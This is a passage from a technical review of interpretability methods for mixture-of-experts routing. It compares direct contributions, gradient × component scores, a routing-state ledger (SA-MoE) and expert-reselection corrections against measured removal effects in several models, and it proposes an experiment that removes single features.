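It is harder to explain why the layer-1 stripe fades when M4E14 is removed. M4E14 runs three layers after M1E9, so removing it can't change what M1E9 wrote. The router weights don't change either, so only the normaliser, RMS(*h*), which Li and colleagues mention as one possible reason, can have changed M1E9's direct contribution. RMS(*h*) must therefore be larger without M4E14 on the relevant tokens.

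This could happen if two outputs mostly cancel. Suppose M1E9 writes 10 units along some direction, M4E14 writes −9 units along it, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it with a length of 3. Removing M4E14 would increase the stream's length from about 3.2 to 10.4. The normaliser would then shrink M1E9's contribution to less than a third of its former size, and its variance to about a tenth.

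If OLMoE works this way, the rank test exaggerates M1E9's influence. Deleting only the +10 leaves M4E14's −9 uncancelled, so the ranking changes a lot. Removing M1E9 from the model could also stop M4E14 from writing its −9, and the stream would then lose only 1 unit along that direction. Nobody has confirmed the cancellation, but it would be easy to test by adding the two experts' contributions together before computing the variance.

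### Checking contributions against full removal

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, compared direct contributions with total effects more systematically. They converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M, into mixture-of-experts models with about 1.4 billion parameters. They made 16 copies of each layer's feed-forward network, randomly replaced about 55% of the weights in each copy, and trained the result on about 30 billion tokens. A shared expert runs for every token, and the router picks two of the 16 others. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

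For each model, they studied 96 routing choices in passages of prose, code and mathematics. They measured the margin as the logit of the second-ranked expert, the last one selected, minus that of the third. They removed earlier components one at a time, reran the rest of the model and recorded the absolute change in this margin. They then tested how well several scores, all computed from the unmodified run, ranked the components by the size of that change.

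| Score | Rank correlation, SmolLM2 | Rank correlation, Gemma | Strongest component found, SmolLM2 | Strongest component found, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the router | 0.125 | 0.231 | 9% | 33% |
| Length of the component's output | 0.662 | 0.600 | 32% | 26% |
| Variance across experts | 0.653 | 0.672 | 9% | 38% |
| Direct contribution to the margin | 0.570 | 0.620 | 21% | 39% |
| Gradient × component | 0.721 | 0.782 | 33% | 52% |

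Gradient × component multiplies each component's output by the gradient of the margin with respect to that output. The gradient passes back through all the layers in between, so the score includes an estimate of how later attention layers, experts and normalisers would respond to a small change in the output. The direct contribution includes only what the component itself adds to the router's input. The difference between the two scores suggests that later layers' responses matter.

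A component's direct contribution helps predict its total effect, but the length of its output vector alone predicted the total effect better in SmolLM2 and about as well in Gemma. Much of the correlation between direct contributions and total effects may therefore arise because removing a larger vector disturbs the model more. The component with the largest direct contribution had the largest total effect in only 21% of SmolLM2 choices and 39% of Gemma choices. This is much better than chance, since there are dozens of candidates, but an explanation that names this component as the main upstream cause would still be wrong most of the time.

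A component's variance doesn't depend on which two experts are competing, yet it correlated better with the total effect on their margin than the direct contribution did. This may be because removing a component changes much of the later computation, so its overall size matters more than its alignment with one pair of router rows. The correlations use absolute effects, so they don't show how often a component that seemed to support an expert actually did.

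These results may not carry over to larger models. Experts that began as partial copies of one network may be more alike than experts trained from scratch, so swapping one for another may have had less effect here. Javat and Kazakov also adapted the direct score from the method of Li and colleagues, who measured variance and did not claim to predict the effects of full removal.

### A complete record that ranks causes poorly

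The same paper introduces an architecture, SA-MoE, that keeps an exact record of one influence on routing. Each router reads 128 extra numbers, called the routing state, alongside the residual stream. The experts can't read this state. After each layer, a small learned component adds a vector to it, and the model keeps every entry between −5 and 5:

*s*(ℓ+1) = clip(*s*(ℓ) + *u*(ℓ), −5, 5)

The change that remains after clipping is called the realised write, Δ*s*(ℓ) = *s*(ℓ+1) − *s*(ℓ). Because the state starts at zero, it always equals the sum of the earlier writes. The state's contribution to the margin between experts *a* and *b* at layer *L* therefore splits exactly:

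(*v*ₐ − *v*_b) · *s*(*L*) = Σ (*v*ₐ − *v*_b) · Δ*s*(ℓ), over all earlier layers ℓ

Here *v*ₐ and *v*_b are the parts of the two router rows that read the state. Javat and Kazakov call this list of terms the routing ledger. The terms need no frozen RMS value because there is no normaliser between the state and the router, and in Javat and Kazakov's checks the terms added up to within about 0.000004. The ledger omits everything that reaches the router through the ordinary residual stream.

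The routers depend heavily on the state. When Javat and Kazakov deleted the state's contribution from one router at a time, the selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of SmolLM2 choices and 69.9% of Gemma choices. The contributions also came from many layers, with over 90% of their total absolute size coming from writes before the most recent one.

To test whether the ledger identifies causes, writes were undone one at a time, and the rest of the model was run again each time. The ledger's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.369 for SmolLM2 and 0.823 for Gemma, compared with 0.769 and 0.890 for gradient × write. In SmolLM2, the ledger identified the strongest write in 25% of choices, compared with 77% for gradient × write. These results cover only one training run per model.

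The ledger omits some effects because a write can change which experts run in intermediate layers, or the weights on their outputs. Those experts then change the residual stream, which affects the target router and later writes.

Clipping can also make the ledger disagree with the total effect. Suppose one entry of the state is 4.5, the clipping limit is 5, and two successive layers each add 0.5 before clipping. The first addition raises the entry to 5 and the second has no effect, so the ledger assigns 0.5 to the earlier layer and nothing to the later one. This correctly records what happened, but removing the earlier addition would not change the target router's input, because the later addition would then raise the entry to 5. The gradient score for the earlier addition is zero, because clipping would remove the effect of a small change to it.

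In an older SmolLM2 checkpoint, about a third of the state's entries at layer 14 were at one of the limits, so such cases may be common. They could help explain why the ledger did much worse on SmolLM2, whose target routers come after more writes than Gemma's.

Even so, writes with large ledger entries do affect the model. Undoing the write with the largest entry changed the margin by 0.276 on average in SmolLM2 and 0.426 in Gemma. It also changed later routing, affecting about 12% of later choices in SmolLM2 and 29% in Gemma, assuming every change replaced one of the two selected experts.

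### When later layers select other experts

Gradients can't fully account for a change of expert, because they describe what happens when the logits move slightly and the same experts keep running. When a logit crosses the top-*k* threshold, the model switches experts and its output can jump.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much error these jumps cause. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which selects eight of 128. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in up to three chosen layers. They then tried to predict how this would change the gap between the scores of the reference answer and a competing answer.

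The main baseline models a gradual change from the old expert's output to the new one's, adding up the slope and curvature of the answer gap at five points along the way. If the gap changes smoothly by 0.2 but also jumps by 0.3 when a later router switches experts, the baseline predicts roughly 0.2 instead of 0.5.

When Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two or three layers at once, at least one later layer selected different experts in 91.5% of cases for Qwen3.6 and 83.5% for Gemma4. They repeated these tests while forcing the other layers to keep their original experts, though the weights on those experts could still change.

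| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect, experts free to change | 0.1078 | 0.4007 |
| Average size of the effect, experts fixed | 0.0983 | 0.3718 |
| Baseline error, experts free to change | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Baseline error, experts fixed | 0.000249 | 0.001385 |

Fixing the experts made the baseline about 220 times as accurate for Qwen3.6 and nearly 90 times as accurate for Gemma4. Using 20 points instead of five barely helped when the experts could change. These results are strong evidence that expert reselection, rather than another nonlinearity, causes most of the baseline's error.

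Fixing the experts reduced the average size of the effect by less than a tenth, but the effects of individual replacements changed more. The effect of the same replacement with the experts free and with them fixed typically differed by 0.0583 in Qwen3.6, more than half the average effect, and by 0.1233 in Gemma4, nearly a third.

Xu and colleagues also add a correction to a gradient-based prediction. For each question, they record the outputs of all the candidate experts, including those that didn't run, and estimate how each output would affect later router logits. They use this simplified model to predict the effect with later experts free to change and again with them fixed, and the difference is the correction. Compared with the five-point baseline, this reduced the error by 60–63% on three sets of questions for Qwen3.6 and by 22–47% for Gemma4. In earlier tests with 16-bit arithmetic,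 the reductions were only about 6% and 14%.

The correction is also slow. It needed 67 seconds of preparation and 44 seconds of derivative calculations, while running 32 edited versions of a question through Qwen3.6 took 2.3 seconds. Running a particular replacement is therefore a better way to find its effect.

The study predicts answer scores, not router margins. But a late router receives a residual stream with the same jumps, so a gradient estimate of an early component's effect on it should have the same weakness. This could partly explain why the correlations in Javat and Kazakov's test were 0.721 and 0.782 rather than 1. Repeating their removals with the intermediate experts fixed would show how much of the shortfall comes from these jumps.

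### The missing test on single features

Features are the most promising way to explain the router's choice in words, but all the removal tests described above concern components and writes. A limited search found no published experiment that removes single features and records whether the router then selects a different expert. Until someone runs one, the claim that the features Lasy and colleagues select affect the router's choice rests on their gradient estimate.

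Removing a feature from the router's input would add little, because the algebra already gives the answer for a linear router. A more useful experiment would start from the stream before the attention block, where the autoencoders were trained:

1. Subtract the feature's activation times its decoder direction, *z*_f *d*_f, and leave the dictionary error in place.
2. Run the attention block, the normalisation and the router again.
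3. Record whether the expert still runs, and how its margin changed.
4. Repeat with other active features whose vectors have a similar length.

The dictionary error has to stay because replacing the whole stream with the reconstruction could itself change the choice. The comparison features are needed because Javat and Kazakov found that length alone predicts much of a component's effect. Only one attention block separates the feature from the router, so there is no other expert layer between them that could change its own selection. This makes the test much cleaner than removing a feature many layers earlier.

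A feature may have contributed to the router's choice even if removing it doesn't change that choice. If an expert's margin is 0.8 and two features with similar meanings each contribute 0.5 to it, removing either leaves the expert selected, but removing both doesn't. Lasy and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in their forecasts, so researchers would have to remove related features together. The joint effect may also differ from the sum of the separate effects. When Xu and colleagues added up the measured effects of single expert replacements to predict the effects of combined replacements, the average error was 0.048 in Qwen3.6, almost half the average size of a combined effect.
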